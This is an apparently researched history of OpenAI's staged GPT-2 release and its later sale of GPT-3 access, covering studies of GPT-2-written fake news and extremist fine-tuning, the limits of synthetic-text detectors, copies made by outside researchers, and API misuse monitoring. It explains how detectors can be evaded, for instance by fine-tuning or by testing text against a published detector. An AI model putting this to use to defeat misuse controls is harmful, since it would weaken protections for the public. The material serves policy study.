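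Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on a seized North Korean ship. They generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. In an online survey, 500 people read the two opening paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real article.

The most successful fake convinced 72 per cent of its readers, against 83 per cent for the real article. The least successful convinced 58 per cent. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and readers of the least credible fake were about as willing to share theirs.

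The 72 per cent figure applies only to the best of three texts that a person had already selected from 20, each of which began with two genuine paragraphs from the New York Times. The other 28 per cent of readers did not necessarily recognise the text as fake, since 17 per cent did not believe the real article either. The study did show that a propagandist willing to throw away most of the output could get something usable.

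Kreps and McCain's study showed much less about whether OpenAI should keep withholding the larger models, because it used a version that anyone could download. OpenAI needed to know how much more convincing the larger versions were. A second study, which OpenAI included in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, addressed this directly.

This time OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models. A program removed obvious junk such as advertisements, but nobody selected the best stories. Kreps and McCain surveyed 200 people per model, showing them different stories and asking how believable, accurate and clear each was. They combined the answers into a credibility score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically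 significant, although 19 people gave the full model's stories top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model. The surveys ran one after another, so small differences between the groups of respondents could also have affected the comparison.

The comments are perhaps more worrying than the scores. Many respondents could not follow the logic of their story, and some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. People who noticed errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. One reader, however, objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

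Kreps and McCain later published their experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, written with Brundage. Readers found text from the smallest of the three models much less credible than the New York Times, but text from the two larger ones about equally credible. By this measure, OpenAI's release of the 774-million-parameter model in August was a larger step than its release of the largest model in November.

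### Training GPT-2 on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie studied a different danger, that extremist groups could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda. Such groups often want a steady supply of comments in their own style to post under videos and in forums, and the details of the comments hardly matter. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that the team fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. The material included manifestos by mass killers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State and 22 issues of an anarchist magazine.

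The team prompted each copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then fed the last sentence of the output back in, repeated this three times and joined the results, which produced about 50 long passages per copy. To check whether the passages matched each copy's ideology, the team looked at which words were unusually common in each set and whether a program could sort the passages into the right groups by topic.

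Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary and themes of its sources, with some lapses. The white supremacist version generated several lines calling for the destruction of Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out opposing arguments to refute them.

These tests measured vocabulary and topic. Newhouse and colleagues planned to have people judge whether the passages were convincing, but had not yet done so. They also did not compare the effort of fine-tuning a model with that of copying existing propaganda, which is plentiful. The study established that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes, but not how much they would gain from doing so or whether the largest model would help them more than the smaller ones.

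### Why 95 per cent accuracy was not enough

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it out, and releasing the model would be less risky. OpenAI's simplest detector looked at how often words and pairs of words occurred. It correctly classified 88 per cent of passages when the synthetic ones came from the smallest model, but only 74 per cent when they came from the largest. Restricting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words made its vocabulary more predictable, and accuracy rose to 97 per cent for the smallest model and 93 per cent for the largest.

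For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. The detector was about 95 per cent accurate on the full model's output, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

The reason is that most posts on a website are written by people. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are synthetic, and uses a detector that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 95 of the synthetic posts but also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. If the moderators delete all 590 flagged posts, only about one in six of the posts they remove will be synthetic.

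At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the detector would catch nearly all the synthetic posts and wrongly flag about ten human ones, or about one at 99.99 per cent. This problem did not appear in OpenAI's own tests because they used equal numbers of human and synthetic passages. With that mix, a detector that is 95 per cent accurate is also right about 95 per cent of the passages it flags.

The figures were also for fairly long passages. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts. Fine-tuning made the output harder to detect. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76 per cent. OpenAI also published its detector, which let people who wanted to evade it test their text against it first.

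The Middlebury team suggested a more modest use for detectors. The one they tried missed most of the output from their fine-tuned models but was almost always right about human writing. They argued that if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have reason to be suspicious. This works only if false alarms are much rarer than that. A detector that wrongly flags one human post in a hundred would make networks of human accounts look suspicious too, and the team had tested only a small sample.

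OpenAI did not expect text analysis to solve the problem alone. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with information about the accounts posting the text, such as how fast they post and how many share an internet address. Websites already used such account information against human spammers.

### Looking for misuse

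While its partners ran experiments, OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. It divided potential abusers into three groups: people with little skill, programmers able to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded organisations such as intelligence services.

It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but very few explicit plans and no malicious code or large-scale misuse. The people discussing it did not seem to understand the technology well enough to do much with it. OpenAI attributed the talk to media attention after the February announcement and said it had declined by mid-May. If that is right, the alarming headlines briefly drew the attention of some of the people OpenAI was worried about to GPT-2, although apparently without much effect.

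This monitoring was best at finding the least dangerous people, because a state agency would not discuss its plans on a public forum. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and it acknowledged that it could not rule out use by states. It also could not observe public misuse of the full GPT-2 before releasing it, so it had to extrapolate from the smaller versions.

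### The decision to release the full model

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. It wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that the Cornell scores had made it more inclined to publish, because the full model was only slightly more credible than the one already available. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI completed the process as planned, partly to give other laboratories an example of a complete staged release. Cameron acknowledged that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

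There is less evidence that what OpenAI learned during the pauses changed what it did. Several of the findings favoured caution. In August, OpenAI wrote that the research on convincing fake news had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it wrote this in the post announcing the release of a larger one. It thought detectors needed to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, but the detector it released with the full GPT-2 was 95 per cent accurate. It also went ahead with the full release even though the Middlebury study had shown that extremists could adapt the model.

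OpenAI had said in August that it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind. But it did not specify how bad the findings would have to be. Two of the four partnerships, with Oregon and Texas, were still under way when OpenAI released the full model, and its final report included detailed studies only from Cornell and Middlebury.

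The second Cornell study comes closest to having influenced the decision, since OpenAI cited it as a reason to release. But it supported a plan OpenAI already had, and it did not require a staged release. Kreps and McCain could have run the same comparison while OpenAI kept all three models private.

OpenAI had to release something before it could observe how forums responded, and what it observed changed its view of the risk. It concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the threat from less capable groups was "not as immediate as we previously thought". The delay also gave OpenAI time to test GPT-2 for bias and publish a document warning users about what it found, such as the model's tendency to describe criminals as men.

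A pause can be worthwhile even if testers find nothing alarming, provided that an alarming result would have stopped the release. GPT-2's staged release did not test that condition, and no known finding stopped or clearly delayed a release.

Outside opinion in August was divided along similar lines. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had done little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had built a copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding the original mainly held up research on countermeasures. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

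### The misuse forecasts in hindsight

In 2024 Jack Clark, by then at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* that all four misuses OpenAI had predicted in February 2019 had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out years later. He said they had so far mattered less than he and his OpenAI colleagues had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had been one they did not foresee, the mass production of poor-quality web pages to make money.

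Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged who would misuse the technology. It had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations have OpenAI's skills and resources. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made language models easy for anybody to use. OpenAI had anticipated part of this by the end of the staged release, though it had sounded much less aware of the problem in February. It warned in its final report that a simple public service for generating text could let unskilled people misuse the technology, and that nobody could tell when this would happen.

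Clark also regretted that OpenAI had not run more experiments. The study of fake news had given people something concrete to discuss, but OpenAI had offered no comparable evidence for its claim that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others.

Clark also did not think a longer delay would have achieved much. He estimated that training GPT-2 had cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and would cost no more than $500 five years later. This was his personal judgement and he had not measured misuse, but he had helped make the original predictions and had little to gain from admitting that their timing was wrong.

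In March 2025, OpenAI published a post that cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". The company attributed this caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden jump, so laboratories could prepare only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, objected strongly. He said none of the caution over GPT-2 had rested on that belief, and that releasing the model in steps while sharing lessons was an early form of the approach OpenAI now recommended.

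The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI wrote then about spam, impersonation and disinformation, not about a sudden jump. OpenAI's later account has some basis, since Cameron saw the decision as partly a rehearsal for more capable models, although such a rehearsal would make sense without a sudden jump. But Brundage made the process sound more orderly than it was at the start, when OpenAI had announced no further steps.

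Brundage was more concerned about what OpenAI might conclude from the episode. He argued that if people treat the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake because little harm followed, they may come to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before delaying any model. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly worried that people would decide OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly what it got wrong. On Clark's account, the mistake was mainly one of timing and scale, which OpenAI could not have learned from watching GPT-2 for nine months.

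## Attempts to replicate GPT-2 and the release of rival models

OpenAI could keep GPT-2 private, but it could not stop anyone else from training a similar model and publishing it. One such release would give spammers and propagandists roughly what OpenAI was withholding. Delaying the release could therefore work only if every group able to build a comparable model also held back, including those that disagreed with OpenAI's decision.

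A model might still be released even if most of the groups able to build it are willing to withhold it. Suppose ten groups can build the model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten do so is only about 35 per cent, and with twenty groups it falls to 12 per cent.

Shevlane argues that AI research was badly suited to this kind of coordination. Nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at the ICML conference in 2020. More than half of the papers came solely from universities, which have little power to stop researchers from publishing. OpenAI also struggled to find out what other groups were doing, because labs tend to keep results private until a paper is ready. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI admitted that it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts".

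Anyone copying GPT-2 needed code, text and computing power. OpenAI had published the code defining the model's structure, and the training text came from public web pages, so the main obstacle was computing power. This cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, but Google was willing to provide it for free.

### Connor Leahy's copy

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

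Leahy had never worked with this type of model before. In a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project had taken him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and between €600 and €800 of his own money. The computing power came free from a Google programme that lends its AI chips, called TPUs, to researchers. He told Shevlane that the chips he first received had too little memory, and that he had more or less given up when Google's team emailed to ask for feedback. When he mentioned what he was trying to do, they offered him a much larger cluster. He estimated that the computing he used was worth around $43,000.

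OpenAI's secrecy was part of the attraction for Leahy. He had assumed the company was hoarding information out of greed, and he thought its announcement had turned GPT-2 into "a myth". He considered himself a hacker and said that putting something off limits made it more enticing to people like him.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had put in its announcement, citing, for example, Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy took the risks more seriously but was still inclined to publish.

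Buck Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind in a conversation. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make future superintelligent systems safe. He did not think releasing this model would do much harm, but he argued that OpenAI was trying to establish a norm of caution before anyone built something far more powerful, and that Leahy would be undermining it. Leahy agreed immediately. He did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm.

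Leahy (2019) announced on 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would not publish the model. He argued that somebody will eventually create a truly dangerous system, and that researchers need accepted safety norms before then. Companies and academics gain from being first, so they are under pressure to rush. Laboratories will stop pausing to check their work if they can expect ridicule for it, or a rival's copy within weeks. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out to be mistaken. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

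This argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, which makes it stronger than OpenAI's own case for withholding the model. But researchers who accept it must defer to a laboratory whose warning they cannot check. A company could exploit this by claiming a danger in order to protect a product, and Leahy originally suspected OpenAI of something similar.

### How good the copy was

Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than the original. On the same day as his decision, he published an *Addendum* with corrected scores, which OpenAI had helped him obtain. The scores are perplexities, which measure a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better.

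| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 did worse on LAMBADA than the earlier record of 99, which GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy suspected that it wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He had overrated it at first because he let training text into his test data and used measures he did not fully understand. Rowan Zellers, whose group had built its own model, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little text.

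Leahy's decision to withhold his model therefore did not keep a dangerous one off the internet. He said that the model's failure had made him more inclined to publish, since it removed most of the safety objections, and that his decision was mostly symbolic. His one practical worry was that somebody could build a good model more cheaply by continuing to train his copy. But he had already published his code and a smaller model, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version.

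The episode showed that an argument about norms could persuade someone whom an argument about misuse had not. It is weak evidence that such arguments would persuade the field in general, because Leahy already admired Shlegeris's institute and shared its concerns about advanced AI. He also did not turn against open release altogether. He later co-founded EleutherAI, whose *Why Release a Large Language Model* defended publishing large models.

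### The Brown University copy

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-size copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. They were master's students at Brown University and had no previous experience with language models.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues presented their replication of GPT-2 as a test of OpenAI's release policy. They argued that delaying a release makes sense only if the model is hard to copy and copying it takes specialist knowledge. Because two students had managed it, they reasoned, many other people could too. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by such models, so releasing one would help defenders.

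The students adapted the code for Grover, the model Zellers's team had built, and barely changed its settings. Like OpenAI, they collected training text from pages linked on Reddit. They then removed near-duplicates, very short documents and Wikipedia articles, which many language model tests use. OpenAI had not explained exactly how it cleaned its data, and its researchers did not reply to the students' questions.

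The copy's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane describes its scores as generally slightly worse than the full model's but better than the 774-million-parameter version's. The copy was the first model of roughly the full GPT-2's ability that the public could easily download.

Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that training their model cost about $50,000. The whole project used around $500,000 worth of free computing from Google because the students trained ten versions, the first of which turned out to be the best. Their post originally gave the larger figure, but they removed it as misleading after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with a spare half a million dollars. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could train the model for less than $10,000 by letting the training run for over a month.

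The students showed that copying GPT-2 required little expertise. They showed less about how many people could afford it, since they had not paid for it themselves. They could have shown that their copy worked by publishing test scores and samples, without giving the weights to people who could not have trained a copy themselves. The case for publishing the weights therefore rested on the claim that defenders needed them.

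Gokaslan thought Google helped because it wanted researchers to publish papers that showed off its chips. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, and for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's chips than on anyone else's. He also recalled that Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code in August for training a model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times GPT-2's size. Both companies had a commercial interest in making language models easier to build, while OpenAI was trying to slow their spread.

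### Grover and the case for giving researchers the weights

Zellers's team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had announced Grover in late May, after about two months' work. It was similar to GPT-2 but specialised in news. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it would write the article. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

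Zellers and his colleagues also found that Grover was the best detector of its own writing. It distinguished its articles from human ones with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best of the other detectors. Zellers concluded that withholding a generator was more dangerous than releasing it, because propagandists could build one anyway and defenders would have had no model to develop detectors with.

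Zellers's team published Grover's code, its detectors and its smaller generators. Researchers had to apply by email for the largest generator, which was comparable in size to the full GPT-2. *Why We Released Grover*, which Zellers wrote for The Gradient that summer, reports that more than 30 research teams had received it by then, whereas OpenAI had four partners.

Zellers vetted applicants lightly. He told Shevlane that he searched for each applicant's name on Google, and that having a real name and perhaps a university address helped. He was not especially worried about the model getting out. He had held back the largest version mainly because publishing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way", and he had heard other language researchers call such models dangerous.

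In The Gradient he argued that the existing models were not good enough to do much damage, because propaganda has to stay on message and keeping Grover on message still took a lot of human work. He also argued that a serious adversary would not need the published weights, since training the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 and a state could afford to train a bigger model. The second argument is a good one about states, but it does not cover spammers and harassers who would use a free model and never train their own.

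The claim that defenders needed the weights was partly right. OpenAI built its own detector from a different model, and outsiders could have tried something similar with the samples it published in May. But OpenAI chose the settings used to generate those samples, and Zellers wanted to vary the settings as an attacker might. He needed the model to do that, but it did not have to be public, and giving it to 30 teams met most of the need.

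Grover also exposed a problem with holding back models according to their size. It was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, one of the main dangers OpenAI had named, so a smaller Grover could be more harmful than a GPT-2 of the same size.

### The companies that waited and the one that did not

Several other groups built comparable models in 2019, and most of them kept the largest one private.

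| Developer | Month in 2019 | Largest model | What else it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | May | Shared with applicants; public in September | Code, detectors and smaller models |
| Hugging Face | May | Withheld | Chatbot demonstration |
| Connor Leahy | June | Withheld | Code and smaller models |
| Facebook and Harvard researchers | June | Withheld | Paper on detecting synthetic text |
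| AI21 Labs (HAIM) | August | Withheld | 345-million-parameter version |
| Nvidia (Megatron) | August | Withheld | Training code |
| Brown University students | August | Published | Training text |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | Published | Code |

Few of those who waited seem to have done so because they thought their model was dangerous. Hugging Face, which then made chatbots and was publicly committed to open source, promised in May not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that the company expected OpenAI to release its model soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, wrote that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news but that it would follow OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Cameron, the senior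 OpenAI employee, said that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia also had less to lose than the others by withholding its model, since only the training code would help it sell chips.

OpenAI did not have to convince other laboratories that GPT-2 was dangerous, because courtesy and fear of embarrassment were enough to delay rival releases for a few months. But these motives weaken once somebody else has released a model. When Zellers's team published the largest Grover in September, it explained that several other large models were already public and that adding one more would do little harm.

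Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL in the same month. According to the paper introducing it, *CTRL* (2019), the model had 1.63 billion parameters and was the largest language model yet released to the public. Users could set the subject or style of its text with "control codes", one of which produced writing in the style of Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories. After February, some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, an obstacle that CTRL partly removed.

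Salesforce took precautions in releasing the model. It had an outside review, consulted the Partnership on AI and set up an email address for discussing the model's use. Shevlane notes that it also asked users not to promote violence, hatred or environmental destruction, though the request had no legal force. Salesforce did not contact OpenAI's policy team. It justified publishing by arguing that other scientists should be able to reproduce the work, that defenders needed the tools, and that self-restraint by researchers was not an adequate way to govern misuse.

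A companion paper from Salesforce, *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), developed the last of these points. It cited Leahy's copy as a sign that OpenAI's self-regulation had achieved little, and argued that knowing something is possible often spurs others more than detailed instructions do. If so, OpenAI's announcement had already done much of what withholding the weights was meant to prevent, by showing every capable laboratory that a bigger model trained on more text would write coherent pages.

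Shevlane thinks that companies found it easier to hold back than universities did, because they review papers before publication, can overrule their researchers, and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about risk. The Brown students fit this pattern. Salesforce had all of these and published anyway, since people who review the risks may still decide to publish.

Some large companies kept withholding language models after OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, when there was no longer a release schedule to respect. Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, citing safety and bias. Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model the following month, a decision Cameron also attributed to concerns about text generation. Cameron had an incentive to see OpenAI's influence in these decisions, and Shevlane could not interview the people who made them.

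### Did withholding GPT-2 provoke more copies?

Five years later Clark suspected that OpenAI's policy had backfired. In his view, people built and published their own models, such as CTRL, Grover and the Brown copy, because they wanted to correct the company's break with the custom of open release. If OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, he thought, fewer people would have copied it, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong".

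The Brown copy fits his theory best. Its creators said they were testing OpenAI's strategy, and they would have had no reason to reproduce a model they could download. Leahy's account of being drawn to a forbidden model also fits, although he never published his full-size copy.

Clark's other examples are weaker. Grover was partly a response to OpenAI, since Zellers objected to the limited access his group had been offered. But it was also a specialised news generator, which his group would not have got from an open GPT-2. Salesforce wanted a model that users could steer, and GPT-2 didn't offer that. Bigger language models were also the obvious next step for the field, and Google and Microsoft kept building them in 2020, when GPT-2 was already free to anyone.

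OpenAI reported on 20 August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model to the public. The groups most able to undercut OpenAI had mostly kept their copies private for six months, which suggests that withholding the model did not at first prompt a rush of public releases. It may still have led to more copying, since some of those groups might not have bothered if the original had been available. The Brown copy was released two days after OpenAI's report, and Grover's largest version and CTRL followed in September.

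The number of extra copies made because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 is a matter of judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened after an open release. Clark is probably right that there were some. Those copies would have shortened the wait for a similar model, but withholding did not make GPT-2's abilities available sooner than an open release, which would have given everyone the full model on 14 February 2019. Shevlane estimates that, with OpenAI withholding it, a malicious user had to wait between four and seven months to download something similar.

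Withholding GPT-2 provoked several groups into spending tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to duplicate it, and they published code that made the next model easier to train. More people learned how to build large language models than would have if they could have just downloaded GPT-2. This was a setback for anyone who hoped to slow the field down, and not just to limit the misuse of GPT-2.

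### The fall in training costs

Falling training costs would have undone the policy even if every laboratory had cooperated. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, based on a public estimate, and about $250 in 2024, before doubling his figures to be cautious. "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade, he wrote.

The cost of training a model comparable to GPT-2 has kept falling. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted figures from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who maintains a small open-source program for training language models. Karpathy put the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 32 Google chips running for a week at $8 per chip per hour. He said he could now train a model that scored slightly higher in about three hours, on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips, for roughly $73. The cost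 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Most of the saving came from using fewer chips for less time. The original run took 5,376 chip-hours and Karpathy's about 24, while the price of a chip-hour fell only from $8 to about $3. Newer chips do far more work in an hour, and researchers have found more efficient ways to train models. The comparison uses an average score across 22 tests, so it does not show that the cheaper model would write an equally convincing fake news article.

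These figures show that a model like GPT-2 could not be kept scarce for long. OpenAI wanted only some months for people to prepare, and at Karpathy's average rate the training cost would only have halved during the nine months of the staged release. But if the same rate held for larger models, one that cost a hundred times as much as GPT-2 would take about five years to become as cheap to train as GPT-2 was in 2019.

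## GPT-3 and the choice to sell access instead of releasing the model

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post or a sample like GPT-2's unicorn story. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, said in a later interview that the company had held the paper back for some months. According to Cameron, the team then made it "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, because they worried about speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence.

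On 11 June OpenAI drew far more attention to GPT-3 by announcing its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let customers use the model over the internet. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's servers, GPT-3 continued it there, and the program received the result. Customers never received the weights. Researchers later used the term "structured access" for this kind of arrangement, in which people use a model through the developer's service and under the developer's rules.

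### The reasons OpenAI gave

In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model:

- Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- Few organisations apart from large companies could run such a big model themselves, so a service would make it available to smaller ones.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access, which it could not do after an open release.

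OpenAI revised the post in September, but it had given the misuse reason from the start, since VentureBeat quoted it when the service launched.

The argument about size was sound, since GPT-3's weights would fill about 700 gigabytes, compared with 6 for GPT-2. Connor Leahy, who was then trying to build a free equivalent, estimated that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. People were already complaining to him that they could not use a model about one-sixtieth the size. He agreed that a service was "in some ways" more open than a download few people could run.

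The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. Selling access through an API let OpenAI make money from the model while still withholding the weights, so the decision was less of a reversal than it seemed.

### How OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3

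At first people had to apply to use the service, and tens of thousands had done so by September 2020. Developers who wanted to build GPT-3 into a product had to pass another review before launch. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the developer would handle misuse. Staff sometimes used test accounts to try to misuse the product.

Reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended a product was. A website that passed any request straight to GPT-3 would let its visitors avoid OpenAI's other controls. OpenAI preferred products that kept to one topic, limited the length of the output or had a person check it.

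The rules prohibited spam, harassment, radicalisation and astroturfing. Later versions also covered uses such as medical diagnosis and sorting tweets by political sentiment.

OpenAI also limited how much text each customer could generate and how quickly. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so OpenAI built programs to look for particular kinds of misuse. One detected political text, in case somebody was using GPT-3 for election propaganda. The limits on output also made the model harder to copy, because a rival with enough of GPT-3's text could use it to train another model.

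These controls worked best when the text looked suspicious. In the summer of 2020, a student at Berkeley passed off GPT-3's self-help articles as human writing for two weeks, and OpenAI did not intervene. The articles were innocuous, and OpenAI could not tell from the text that he was publishing them without disclosing that GPT-3 wrote them.

### Changing the rules after launch

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and could not undo any stage. By selling access to GPT-3 instead, it could offer its largest model straight away, watch how customers used it and then change the rules for using it.

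OpenAI intervened in April 2021 over *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that used GPT-3 to continue players' stories. OpenAI's monitoring showed that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked the game's developer to add a filter. Players complained about their privacy and about false alarms, including one triggered by the phrase "8-year-old laptop". If the developer had held its own copy of GPT-3, OpenAI could still have made the request, but it could not have threatened to cut off access.

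OpenAI also learned that some of its rules were misdirected. It had initially limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that allowing longer output in a trial had made little difference to rule-breaking. It now thought short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater danger. Eric Zelikman had made a similar argument about GPT-2 in 2019.

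By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. This gave OpenAI much better information about misuse than watching internet forums had during the release of GPT-2. But OpenAI did not publish detailed figures, and it could count only the misuse it caught.

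In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, saying its safeguards had improved enough to let developers in supported countries sign up directly. At the same time, it banned adult content because its systems could not reliably separate acceptable from harmful material.

OpenAI (2024) later gave a more serious example of withdrawing access, saying in a submission to a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. But the hackers could still switch to a published model, so cutting them off achieves most when published models are much worse than OpenAI's.

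Commercial interests also limited OpenAI's power to reverse a decision. Banning a use it had allowed could ruin a paying customer's business, so OpenAI had a reason to ask for changes instead, as it did with *AI Dungeon*.

### What the GPT-2 dispute contributed

Another OpenAI employee (pseudonym Robin) described putting models behind an API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". The dispute played a smaller role in Cameron's account of how the service began. In early 2020 some researchers wanted an internal tool so that more colleagues could try the company's large models, because they had noticed that this led to new discoveries. Staff then realised that GPT-3 might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron said a product would help that relationship.

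Commercial need therefore explains much of the decision to sell access, and the model's size made the plan workable. GPT-3 was much harder to copy than GPT-2, which would have faced competition from free copies within months if a company had sold access to it. Customers also had less need for their own copy of GPT-3, because they could often get it to do a new task by including a few examples in the prompt.

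OpenAI's earlier warnings about GPT-2 explain its reviews of customers' products better than commerce or the model's size does. It had said publicly that a weaker model might be dangerous, so it could hardly sell a stronger one without addressing misuse. Its announcement included a question about what it would do about misuse "given what you've previously said about GPT-2", and its early rules concentrated on the dangers it had warned about in 2019. Other companies already sold AI through APIs, but Robin thought they rarely inspected customers' products so closely.

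This is fairly good evidence that the GPT-2 episode shaped the controls, but weaker evidence that outside critics did. Some OpenAI staff had been working on misuse since before the dispute and might have written similar rules anyway.

The critics' influence is easier to see in how OpenAI treated researchers. In 2019, researchers complained about being shut out, and OpenAI negotiated separate agreements with four institutions. Within months of launching the GPT-3 service, it had given free access to researchers at more than 15 universities. This answered part of the complaint, but it was also much easier to arrange than the earlier agreements, because OpenAI no longer had to trust each university with the weights.

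### What researchers could and could not do

Researchers used the service to test GPT-3's mathematics, truthfulness and bias against Muslims. Studies like these need only the model's answers. Outside users also got much better computer code from GPT-3 than OpenAI's staff had.

Studying how a model produces its answers requires access to the signals inside it. Leahy described an experiment on a smaller model in which his group trained a program to recognise qualities such as rudeness from these signals. The program performed better with signals from deeper layers, until the final layer, where its performance collapsed. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could repeat this on GPT-3, because the service did not show those signals. Outsiders also could not search the training data to check whether an impressive answer was copied from the web.

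Robin replied that researchers did not need the largest models for this sort of work, because so much about smaller ones remained unexplained. This argument was reasonable in 2021, but it does not help anyone studying abilities that appear only in large models. Cost was another obstacle. One academic described a student who had to ration her experiments to stay within a monthly quota.

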